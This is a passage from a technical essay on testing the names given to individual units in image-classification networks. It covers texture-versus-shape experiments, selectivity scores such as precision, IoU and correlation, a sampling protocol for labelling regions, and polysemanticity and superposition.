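Another test is to show the network invented letters. If lines of random strokes activate the unit as strongly as real words do, the unit responds to the general look of writing.

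To use text in classifying ImageNet images, a network may only need to detect what writing looks like. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets identify book jackets mainly by the text on the cover and confuse them with T-shirts and websites that contain text. The patches in these networks are at most 33 pixels wide, less than half the width of an average pool5 field, so a pool5 unit could easily detect text in the same way.

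### Scrambling the arrangement

To find out whether a unit responds to a whole object or only to its texture, one can cut the image into squares and shuffle them. This keeps the fur of a dog but breaks up its face. Whatever activates the unit may end up anywhere in the shuffled image, so one should record the highest activation at any position and average it over several shuffles.

The squares must be smaller than the unit's measured field. Cutting a 227-pixel crop into 3 × 3 squares gives pieces 76 pixels wide, and a pattern that fills a pool5 field could fit intact inside one of them. A 6 × 6 grid gives 38-pixel pieces, about four per field, and a 12 × 12 grid gives 19-pixel pieces, about 14 per field. If the activation stays high with 38-pixel pieces but drops sharply with 19-pixel ones, the pattern is probably smaller than the field, about the size of an eye or a few letters.

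Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which might activate a unit for grids or window frames. Shuffling a photograph that doesn't contain the named thing shows how much of the activation comes from these edges.

Texture synthesis avoids the edges by generating a new image with the same local statistics as the original. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of such images correctly, compared with 90.1% of the originals, although people found many of them hard to recognise.

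When these images are used to test a single unit, the algorithm should match statistics from a different network. It matches statistics of a network's hidden layers, including the average squared activation of every unit in them. If those layers include the unit under test, its activation will stay high by construction.

### Drawings and synthetic stimuli

Silhouettes and line drawings remove the texture and keep the outline. Geirhos and colleagues tried both on AlexNet and three other networks, using 160 photographs that all four had classified correctly. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of the edges. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the networks had not been trained on such images, so the unfamiliar style may partly explain the poor results.

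For a single unit, a high activation is more informative than a low one. If the "dog face" unit responds strongly to a line drawing of a dog, it can't depend on fur. If it doesn't respond, and nearly all of the other 255 units also have low activations, the drawing style is probably the problem.

Synthetic stimuli allow more precise tests because researchers can vary one property at a time. A good example is *Curve Detectors* (2020), in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied a family of units in InceptionV1, an ImageNet network. They drew artificial curves and varied properties such as orientation. Each unit responded most to one orientation and gradually less as the curve turned away from it, while brightness, texture and colour made little difference. This gradual decline is hard to explain if the unit responds to something that merely tends to accompany curves.

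For the unit that responds to dog faces and dot arrays, one could vary the number, size, spacing or contrast of the dots while holding the other three constant. This is harder to do for a supposed dog-face unit, because there is no simple way to draw faces that differ in only one property.

### Images optimised to activate the unit

Photographs often show things together, such as eyes and fur, or fish and water, whereas an image optimised to activate the unit should include mainly what raises the activation. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare such optimised images with the photographs that activate the same units most. They suggest that a unit with baseballs in its top photographs may actually respond to stripes, and that one with animal faces may respond to snouts.

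The dark-spots hypothesis would be supported if several optimised images for the R-CNN unit showed dark dots without fur or ears. The runs would need to start from different images, because a unit that responds to two patterns may produce dots in one run and a dog's face in another.

Unconstrained optimisation tends to produce fine, noisy patterns that don't occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as shifting the image slightly at every step so that only patterns robust to the shift remain. These constraints affect which textures appear, so a detail is more convincing if it also appears under different constraints.

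### Texture and shape in ImageNet networks

Experiments on whole networks give some indication of which kinds of unit to expect. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They then recorded whether networks and people named the shape or the texture. Among the answers that matched one of the two, the shares were:

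| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

AlexNet had the weakest preference for texture of the four networks, so generalizing from the others may overstate how many of its units detect textures. The preference also depends on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, and its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

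BagNets provide further evidence that small patterns are enough for ImageNet classification. With patches only 17 pixels wide, the right label was among their top five predictions for 80.5% of the images, about as often as for AlexNet.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the 2018 conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed texture has an unfair advantage because it fills the background as well as the object, and that it also carries colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

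Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They report how much of the original accuracy remained:

| Change to the photograph | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed away | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| 3 × 3 squares shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| 6 × 6 squares shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% |

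They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the shape of an object's parts. But by their own measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The drop to 28% may be partly because the shuffle was the more drastic change.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people also had trouble recognising the repainted images. When 88 participants named the textures, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the textures was 0.80 for a new set of images, which show either a clean shape or a clean texture.

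ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the repainted images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures for the new set, so the result shows that the network can use both kinds of information, but not which it uses when a photograph contains both.

Recognising local shapes is also different from recognising how they fit together. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets a pair right only if it recognises both objects, and chance is about 1%. ResNet-50 succeeded on 16.67% of the pairs, BagNets on 1.4% to 5.5%, and a large CLIP-type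 network on 77.78%.

Training on repainted images increased the measured preference for shape but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network can therefore show a preference for shape in the 2018 test even if its output depends little on how the parts are arranged.

The papers disagree partly because they define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes as long as they repeat, whereas Burgert and colleagues count object parts as local shape. The findings agree more than the papers' titles suggest, since they all indicate that older ImageNet networks depend heavily on patterns much smaller than the object.

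An average pool5 field can contain a wheel but not a car that fills the proposal. So if a pool5 unit's top regions show cars, "wheel" or "headlight" is a better first guess than "car". The whole-network results can't confirm that guess for a particular unit. That requires testing the unit itself, for example by repainting its top photographs and checking whether its activation depends on the outline or the surface.

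### Parts and objects in successive layers

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared the layers of a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used a newer version of Network Dissection, in which pixels are labelled by a segmentation network rather than by people, and each unit's region is where its activations are in their top 1%. The IoU cutoff is still 0.04.

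The table gives the number of different concepts matched by units in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, and in conv5_1, two layers earlier:

| Kind of concept | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 28 | 51 |
| Object parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

These are numbers of concepts, not units. Conv5_3 has 512 units, and several of them can match the same concept, such as "airplane" or "head".

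The number of object classes nearly doubles over the two layers, while the number of parts falls slightly. The larger receptive field may partly explain this. By the same calculation as for AlexNet, the theoretical field grows from 132 pixels in conv5_1 to 196 in conv5_3, so a unit in the later layer can combine parts that are further apart.

Some of the 51 object classes may be counted only because of part units. Suppose a unit marks exactly the tails of airplanes, and tails make up 10% of all airplane pixels. Its IoU with "airplane" is then 0.10, well above the cutoff, so it will be labeled an airplane unit unless a label for tails fits better. One of the actual airplane units has an IoU of 0.09, so it could be a unit that marks whole airplanes imprecisely or one that marks only a part of them.

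The list of concepts includes materials and colours but no separate group for patterns such as dots, so we can't tell from the table how common texture units are.

### Units that respond to photographs, drawings and names

Some units in CLIP are much better candidates for concept units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes units near the output of CLIP's image network that respond to a person or character in several forms. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, photographs of spiders and the written word "spider".

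A photograph of a man in costume and a word in black letters have no obvious texture or outline in common, so a single visual pattern is a poor explanation for this unit. They share a meaning, and the captions used in training provided a signal for connecting them. AlexNet's training labels provided no comparable signal for connecting a person's face with the person's written name, so a pool5 unit that responded to both would more likely be detecting two unrelated patterns.

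The CLIP units respond to more than the person or character they are named after. The unit for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. CLIP also responds to writing, which can mislead it. When researchers attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Testing a name for such a unit therefore requires photographs of the person without any writing, and images of the written name without the person.

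## Testing the name on all images, not only the top ones

The main R-CNN figure shows 16 regions per unit out of about 10 million, or 0.00016%, but the units respond to far more. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) reports that 27.7% of pool5 outputs are above zero on average. If the same share holds for region proposals, a typical unit at one position responds to about 2.8 million of them, and the figure shows one in 173,000 of those responses.

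The responses left out are also weaker. The lowest activation in the main figure is 0.6 of the unit's maximum, so the figure shows nothing below that level. Weak responses can still matter to the network, since classifiers that read pool5 lose little accuracy when every non-zero activation is set to 1.

Top regions are evidence of a unit's precision at a very high threshold, but they give no information about its recall. A unit whose ten strongest inputs are all cats may still fail to respond to most other cats.

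### Scoring one unit as a classifier

Agrawal and colleagues searched pool5 for what neuroscientists call grandmother cells, which respond only to one specific thing, such as a grandmother's face. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to every cat and to nothing else, so it would have high precision and recall, and therefore a high AP.

One study ran AlexNet on the hand-drawn object boxes of VOC 2007 and kept the highest of each unit's 36 activations in each box. Ranking the boxes by this value gives the unit an average precision (AP) for each of the 20 classes.

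Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit that came close to being a grandmother cell. For most classes, even the best units lost much of their precision at modest recall.

The test is easier than a search through region proposals because every box contains an object from one of the 20 classes, so a people unit's AP doesn't drop if the unit also responds to tree trunks. A high AP is also easier to get for common classes, since a unit with random responses has an AP about equal to the class's share of the boxes. But the test underrates part units. A perfect wheel detector would get a mediocre AP for cars, because buses and motorbikes have wheels too.

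PASCAL has no classes for text, dot arrays or reflections, so these results neither support nor undermine the names of the R-CNN units named after them. A comparable test for text would need photographs with a box around every piece of writing, and other boxes around regions without writing, preferably including railings and barcodes.

### How many units a class needs

Agrawal and colleagues also counted how many pool5 units it takes to recognise a class. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. The table gives the number of units needed for 50% and 90% of the AP that all 256 achieve together, before and after fine-tuning on PASCAL:

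| Class | 50%, before | 50%, after | 90%, before | 90%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 1 | 35 | 30 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Bottle | 10 | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |

After fine-tuning, 11 of the 20 classes needed 30 to 40 units to reach 90%. The larger numbers are imprecise because the sizes tested jump from 50 to 80 and then to 100.

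A single unit provides half of the full performance for people, so "people" is a plausible name for it. But the network's information about people is spread over at least ten units. For birds, no small group of units is enough, so pool5 probably has no single "bird unit".

Different classes also rely on different units. Agrawal and colleagues compared the 50 most useful of the 256 units for each class and found little overlap, although related classes shared more. Two random sets of 50 would share about ten. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that pool5 is mostly a distributed code, in which several units together identify a class. Girshick and colleagues had already suggested a similar mixture of a few class-tuned units and many units for shape, texture, colour and material.

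Units closer to the output are more specialised. In fc7, after fine-tuning, a single unit gave half of the full performance for 18 of the 20 classes, and two units gave 90% for people and for cars.

One can also measure a unit's specialisation without naming it. Agrawal and colleagues set a threshold, listed the class labels of all responses above it, and computed the entropy of that list. Entropy is 0 bits if every response is to the same class and 4.3 bits if the responses are spread evenly over 20 classes. They repeated this at every threshold and took the area under the curve of entropy against threshold, so weak responses count too. By this measure, units become steadily more class-specific from conv1 to fc7.

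### A Monarch unit that misses most Monarchs

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of how selective a unit is. They recorded about 5,200 units in AlexNet's conv5, fc6 and fc7 on the 721,536 ImageNet training photographs that the network classified correctly. Unit 1199 in fc6 shows how far the measures can disagree. Here A is the class of Monarch butterflies:

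| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 strongest images that belong to A | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | (mean for A − mean for the rest) / (mean for A + mean for the rest) | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Highest value of recall + specificity − 1 at any threshold | 0.82 |
| Recall of the top 60 | Share of A that is among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |

(Specificity is the share of images outside the class that stay below the threshold.)

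Of the unit's 60 strongest images, 59 show Monarchs, so it would pass the 75% precision cut that Zhou and colleagues used. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, and those 59 are only 5% of them. The average Monarch has an activation of 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all. The unit is in fc6, which reads all 9,216 values of pool5, so it isn't a pooled unit. But showing only the top regions would be just as misleading for a pooled unit with the same distribution.

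CCMAS can also mislead. A unit that responds to only one photograph of a class has the highest possible value, 1.0, because its mean activation for images outside that class is zero. The conv5 unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.75, had no more than 5 images from any one class among its top 100.

Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activate a unit more strongly than every image from other classes. The highest share for any unit in the three layers was 8%, again for Monarchs. Results were similarly poor when they allowed 5% of the responses to be wrong, so a few odd photographs can't explain the low figure.

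These scores are probably too low for units with general meanings, because ImageNet's categories are narrow. The top images for a unit that responds to all dogs would come from many breeds, so its precision for each breed would be low. People saw dogs in images optimised to activate one conv5 unit. The photograph that activated this unit most belonged to the class "flat-coated retriever", while the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

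For buses, Gale and colleagues avoided this problem by combining school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. They examined units that Network Dissection had named "bus", using 100,000 photographs of which 300 showed buses:

| Network | IoU | Buses among top 100 images | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 41 | 12 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 53 | 158 | 15 |
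| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 | 73 | 23 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.08 | 58 | 126 | 22 |

The third unit has the highest IoU for "bus" in its network, but none of its 100 strongest images shows a bus. The two results don't contradict each other, because Network Dissection used different photographs and scored pixels. But a unit with a respectable IoU for a concept may not have that concept in its top images.

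In another experiment, people looked at panels of 100 images optimised to activate a unit, and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of conv5 units. This figure excludes units with other clear meanings, because the instructions told viewers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A perfect dot-array unit would therefore count as a failure. The method also misses many real object units. Only 59.3% of AlexNet's output units met the 80% threshold, even though each was trained to represent a category.

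### Why rare things cause so many false alarms

Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the Monarch unit's maximum-informedness threshold are not Monarchs. By their own counts, the figure can be at most about 98.7%, because the 72 Monarchs with zero activation limit both recall and the number of false alarms. The percentage is high largely because Monarchs are rare, so it does not by itself show that the unit is a poor detector.

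The paper doesn't give recall and specificity separately for this unit. A recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, for example, would produce the informedness of 0.82. The unit would then respond to 1,117 of the 1,241 Monarchs and to 57,624 (8%) of the 720,295 other images, so its precision would be 1,117 / 58,741, or about 2%.

The same unit would look very different in other image sets:

| Monarchs as a share of all images | Precision |
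|---|---|
| 0.17% (as here) | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 50% | 92% |

Precision figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the named thing is about equally common in both sets of images. This may be one reason Agrawal and colleagues found a few good detectors among 20 classes while Gale and colleagues found none among 1,000.

"False-alarm rate" usually means the share of non-Monarchs above the threshold, which is 8% in this example. Gale and colleagues define it that way, but in their results they use it for the share of responses that are wrong, which is 98%.

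The rarity of the class doesn't explain the low recall, because recall doesn't depend on how common a class is. At a threshold high enough that nearly every response is correct, the unit responds to only 5% of the Monarch images. The criticism of names based on top images therefore holds, though the 99% figure overstates it.

The false alarms may also suggest a better name. If most of them contained orange and black patterns, "orange and black pattern" would have much higher precision than "Monarch". That name might also explain the misses, such as a Monarch photographed with folded wings.

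How much this counts against calling units "object detectors" depends on what the term means. Gale and colleagues mention a strict sense, in which a unit separates the class perfectly, and a looser one, in which some threshold gives more hits than either misses or false alarms. They accept that someone might defend an even lower standard. With the assumed values, a response from the Monarch unit makes a Monarch about 11 times as likely as before. Later layers can usefully combine that with other evidence, but a reader who sees the label "Monarch detector" will expect the unit to be much more reliable.

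### Choosing a score that can reject a bad name

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe most tests of a unit's name as comparing two lists. One list contains the unit's activation for every image, and the other records whether the named thing is present. The tests differ in the formula that compares the lists, who or what supplies the labels, whether pixels or whole images are labeled, and which images are used.

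Their example is a unit that responds only to pets, tested on photographs of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", because every dog activates it. IoU identifies the right name. (The paper swaps the terms precision and recall, because it treats the activation as the thing to predict from the name.)

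Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on the scores themselves. They took units with a known or well-fitting name and removed half of its labels at random, which imitates a name that is too specific. Then they doubled the number of labels at random, which imitates one that is too general. A good score should fall both times. They also tested how well each score separates right from wrong names for units whose function is known, with 1 as a perfect result:

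| Score | Fell when labels were removed | Fell when labels were added | Separation of right and wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% of units | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC, as in *CoSy* | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| AP, with activation as the score | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

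Asking people whether a name fits the top images measures only precision, so it can't catch names that are too general. Tests on generated pictures show whether the named thing activates the unit, but not what else does, so they can't catch names that are too narrow. For the pet unit, "dog" would score perfectly. This limitation applies to *LINE*'s AUC of 0.95 and to the activation rate that Ji and colleagues use for hidden units, which have no official category to compare with.

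Most of the failures come from rare concepts. The label "never a Monarch" is correct for 99.8% of the images in Gale and colleagues' set, so accuracy barely distinguishes a perfect name from a useless one. In a simulation, every score except precision could detect the added labels for concepts present in more than 10% of images.

Correlation did best in both tests, partly because it uses the strength of the response. If a is a unit's activation for an image and c is 1 when the named thing is present and 0 otherwise, the correlation is the average over all images of

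(a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

Suppose the six animal photographs have activations of 20, 12, 18, 2, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.95 for "pet", 0.87 for "dog" and 0.18 for "cat". The correlation for "dog" is fairly high because the dogs activate the unit most, but it is lower than for "pet" because the cat also has an activation of 12.

A name can also score high by chance, especially if an algorithm has tried thousands of names. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) bounds how far a name's score on the test images can be from its true score. The bound depends on the number of candidate names and on how quickly the score converges as the number of images grows.

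For a score that is simply a share of n randomly chosen images, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) illustrates the effect. With 95% confidence, the error for all K candidate names is at most

√(ln(40K) / 2n)

For one name tested on 100 images, the margin of error is 0.14. For a list of 20,000 words it rises to 0.26, so a word that appears to fit 60% of the images might fit only 34%. With 50,000 images, the margin is about 0.01 even for the whole list. The result assumes randomly chosen images, so it does not apply to a name chosen and tested on the top regions.

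### Predicting responses to new images

Several papers from 2026 test whether a unit's top images are enough to predict its response to other images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a vision-language model a unit's 20 top images with their activation maps. The model describes what the unit responds to, then predicts which of ten new images will activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

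The same paper varied the number of top images shown to the model. With more images, the model classified fewer units as having a single meaning, and the result began to settle at about 20 images. The R-CNN figure uses slightly fewer, 16 regions, and even the top 20 images all come from the extreme end of the range of activations.

*From Activation to Intervention* instead has a language model read an explanation of a feature and predict which of two images activates the feature more, using five pairs for each of 1,000 features. The paper excludes features that are active too often, hardly ever or mainly on backgrounds, so the accuracy covers only features without these problems.

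Images that activate the unit weakly can also improve the name before it is tested. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs each top image with one that has a similar meaning but activates the unit only weakly, then asks for a description of the difference. For a unit tentatively named "people", one pair might be a portrait of a man in a shirt and tie and a similar portrait of a man in a T-shirt. Two or three such pairs would suggest the name "collar".

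Zaigrajew and colleagues make the contrasting image with an image generator, which removes the named object and keeps the rest of the scene. For a unit they had named "barometer", removing or altering the barometer reduced the activation. This is good evidence that the barometer mattered in that photograph, but the unit may still not respond to other barometers, or may also respond to clocks.

### A protocol for one pool5 unit

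For people, cars and the other PASCAL classes, the existing boxes are enough to compute precision and recall over all proposals. For text or reflections, someone has to label a sample. The following procedure covers the whole range of activations:

1. Divide the photographs into two halves. Choose the name from the top regions of the first half and test it on the second.
2. Write down what counts, such as "any writing, legible or not, inside the unit's measured receptive field". Writing elsewhere in the crop can't affect the unit much, so it shouldn't count as a miss.
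3. Sort the proposals of the second half into bands by activation, with a separate band for zero.
4. Draw 50 random regions from each band and shuffle them.
5. Have two people label the regions without seeing the activations.
6. Multiply the share of regions with text in each band by the number of regions in that band.

Here are invented results for a text unit and 5 million proposals:

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Regions in the band | Text in 50 sampled regions | Estimated regions with text |
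|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 1,000 | 49 | 980 |
| 60–80% | 14,000 | 40 | 11,200 |
| 40–60% | 60,000 | 20 | 24,000 |
| 20–40% | 225,000 | 5 | 22,500 |
| Above 0 to 20% | 1,100,000 | 2 | 44,000 |
| 0 | 3,600,000 | 1 | 72,000 |

When only activations above 60% of the unit's maximum count as responses, precision is 81% but recall is only 7%. With the threshold at 40%, precision is 48% and recall is 21%. If every non-zero activation counts, precision is 7% and recall is 59%. The top 16 regions would all be above the 60% threshold, so looking only at them would suggest that the unit is an almost perfect text detector.

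The recall figures are very uncertain because they depend on one region in the zero band. Finding text in 1 of 50 regions is compatible with a true share from 0.05% to 11%, so recall above the 60% threshold could be between 2.5% and 12%. Precision above that threshold depends only on the top two bands, so this problem doesn't affect it.

Importance sampling makes better use of the labels. In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely each image was to contain the named thing. They then sampled more heavily from images whose estimate and unit activation together would affect the correlation most. To correct for this, they gave an image that was 20 times as likely to be sampled as under uniform sampling a twentieth of the weight. Without this correction, a sample with many top images favours names that are too general, as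 the last row of the table of scores shows.

Importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. Labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three raters would have cost about $600 per name. Labelling 90 images with two raters cost $0.72 per name, with an expected error of 12% to 16% in the correlation.

Careless labels are a bigger problem for rare things. Suppose 1% of 50,000 images contain text and raters are wrong 13% of the time, the error rate in that study. One rater would correctly mark 435 images with text and wrongly mark 6,435 without it. Even if two raters both say yes to a random image, the probability that it contains text is

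0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

A third yes raises it to 0.75. Oikarinen and colleagues use this calculation instead of a majority vote, and they replace the flat 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image. This cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth. For a single pool5 unit, it may be simpler for one careful person to check every region marked as text in the two lowest bands, where a few mistakes change the estimated recall most.

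Regions where text fails to activate the unit can help refine its name. If that text is mostly large single letters, "lines of small print" is a better name than "text". One can test the new name on the same labelled regions after adding a label for letter size, but the final score should come from a fresh sample because the name comes from these regions.

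## Separating the patterns that one unit responds to

Refining the name doesn't help with every unit. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found a unit in the penultimate layer of a 50-layer ResNet that responds strongly to both printed letters and orcas. No ordinary word covers both, and naming the unit after only one would miss many of its responses.

A *polysemantic unit* responds strongly to two or more unrelated patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that changing the unit's activation must also affect how the network handles those patterns. Most studies of vision networks examine only the responses.

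### Why a network might share its units

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more patterns than it has units. Suppose a layer has four units and the network needs to register six patterns. Each pattern could activate a different pair of units:

| Pattern | Active units |
|---|---|
| Letters | 1 and 2 |
| Orcas | 1 and 3 |
| Wheels | 1 and 4 |
| Grass | 2 and 3 |
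| Windows | 2 and 4 |
| Faces | 3 and 4 |

The top regions of unit 1 would look like a random assortment of letters, orcas and wheels. Later layers can still identify each pattern from the pair of units it activates, as long as only one pattern is present. Letters and faces together activate all four units, as do orcas and windows, so later layers couldn't distinguish these two combinations.

Such collisions are rare if the patterns are rare. If each of the six appears independently in 1% of images, two or more appear together in 0.15%. If each appears in 10%, two or more appear together in 11%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore predicts that rare patterns will share units and frequent ones will need cleaner representations. This fits an observation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in its later layers. Those layers represent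 things like floppy ears, which are less common in photographs than the edges that early layers detect.

A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result that random starting weights can place several patterns on one unit even when there are more units than patterns. Barez and colleagues also call superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

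### How one pattern hides another

Even a small difference in activation strength can keep a second pattern out of a montage of 16 regions. Suppose an image set contains 10,000 regions with letters and 10,000 with orcas. Letters activate a unit at 10 on average and orcas at 8, and each set of activations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

On average, the 16 strongest regions would include only 0.4 orcas, so about two montages in three would show only letters. Even the top 100 would include only about four orcas. The montage would make the unit look like a text detector, even though orcas would make up 37% of all the regions with a fairly strong activation (above 8).

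Images optimised to activate the unit don't always separate the patterns either. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit in fc6 whose optimised images showed the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of the optimisation's starting point.

### Clustering the top patches

Researchers have automated the search for separate groups among a unit's top patches. The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) of Gupta and Kumar works as follows:

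1. Cut out the patches around the unit's 50 highest activations.
2. Embed each patch, which means using CLIP's image network to turn it into a list of 512 numbers. Similar patches get similar lists.
3. Sort the patches into two, three, four and five clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each patch to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
4. Keep the number of clusters that gives the best separation.
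5. Compare the result with chance.

The silhouette coefficient measures how well the clusters are separated. If a is a patch's average distance from the other patches in its cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster, its coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b). For example, a patch with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.6. The score S is the average coefficient over all patches.

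The procedure always produces at least two clusters, so it splits even a unit that responds only to dog faces. To judge whether a split is meaningful, Gupta and Kumar compute two more scores. Q measures how well the clusters match the category labels of the photographs, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. D measures how clearly one phrase fits each cluster. CLIP is used to compare each cluster's average with 1,602 phrases, and D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

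They then compute each score on 20 randomised versions of the data, and convert the real score to

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (score − random mean) / random standard deviation

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations above chance becomes 0.88. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores:

PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

A unit at chance on all three has a PSI of 0.125, and a unit two standard deviations above chance on all three has 0.68. The scores are multiplied, so a single low score keeps the index low.

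The table gives the AUC for the two ResNet stages they tested, layer3 and layer4. Here it is the probability that a real unit scores higher than a randomised one:

| Score | AUC, layer4 | AUC, layer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ŝ alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Q̂ alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| D̂ alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| PSI | 0.987 | 0.940 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the AUC for layer4 as 0.599, but the introduction and the table both put it at about 0.99.)

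The perfect result for Ŝ is hard to explain. Gupta and Kumar say they produced its randomised data by applying a random rotation to the same embeddings, which they say destroys the clusters. But a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the silhouette should stay the same, apart from small differences due to where k-means starts. Either the procedure differed from the description, or something other than clustering separates the two groups. A better comparison would shuffle each of the 512 numbers separately among the patches, which does break up clusters.

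The other two scores also have problems. Suppose the 50 patches of a texture unit come from photographs with 50 different labels, and k-means splits them evenly. Q is then 0.30, as it would be for any even split, so Q̂ stays at chance however distinct the two textures are. D doesn't compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters of dog faces could both have a wide gap with "dog face" as the best phrase.

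The examples in the paper look sensible. The patches of channel 1680 in layer4 split 54% to 46% into column-like structures and foliage, while channel 1721 responds consistently to dog faces and has a lower PSI. The median score in layer4 was also above the 75th percentile in layer3, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity grows with depth. However, units in later layers also match ImageNet's categories better, which could raise Q̂ and D̂ even if the units were no more polysemantic.

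### Swapping patches between clusters

To check that the clusters matter to the unit, Gupta and Kumar took ten units with a high PSI and replaced the patch that activated the unit most in an image:

| Replacement | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | +0.15 of the unit's typical range |
| Patch from the unit's other cluster | Significant decrease |
| Patch from an unrelated unit | Significant decrease |
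| Patch from the same cluster, pasted elsewhere in the image | About 0 at the original position |

They take this as evidence that the clusters have a causal effect. The result shows that the unit distinguishes between the clusters, but the second row is odd for a polysemantic unit, because the patch from the other cluster is also among the unit's 50 strongest and should keep the activation high. Perhaps the patch did not fit the rest of the image, which also lies within the unit's large receptive field. A more direct test would be to show each pattern alone on a plain background and check that both activate the unit.

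### When the clusters come from the embedding model

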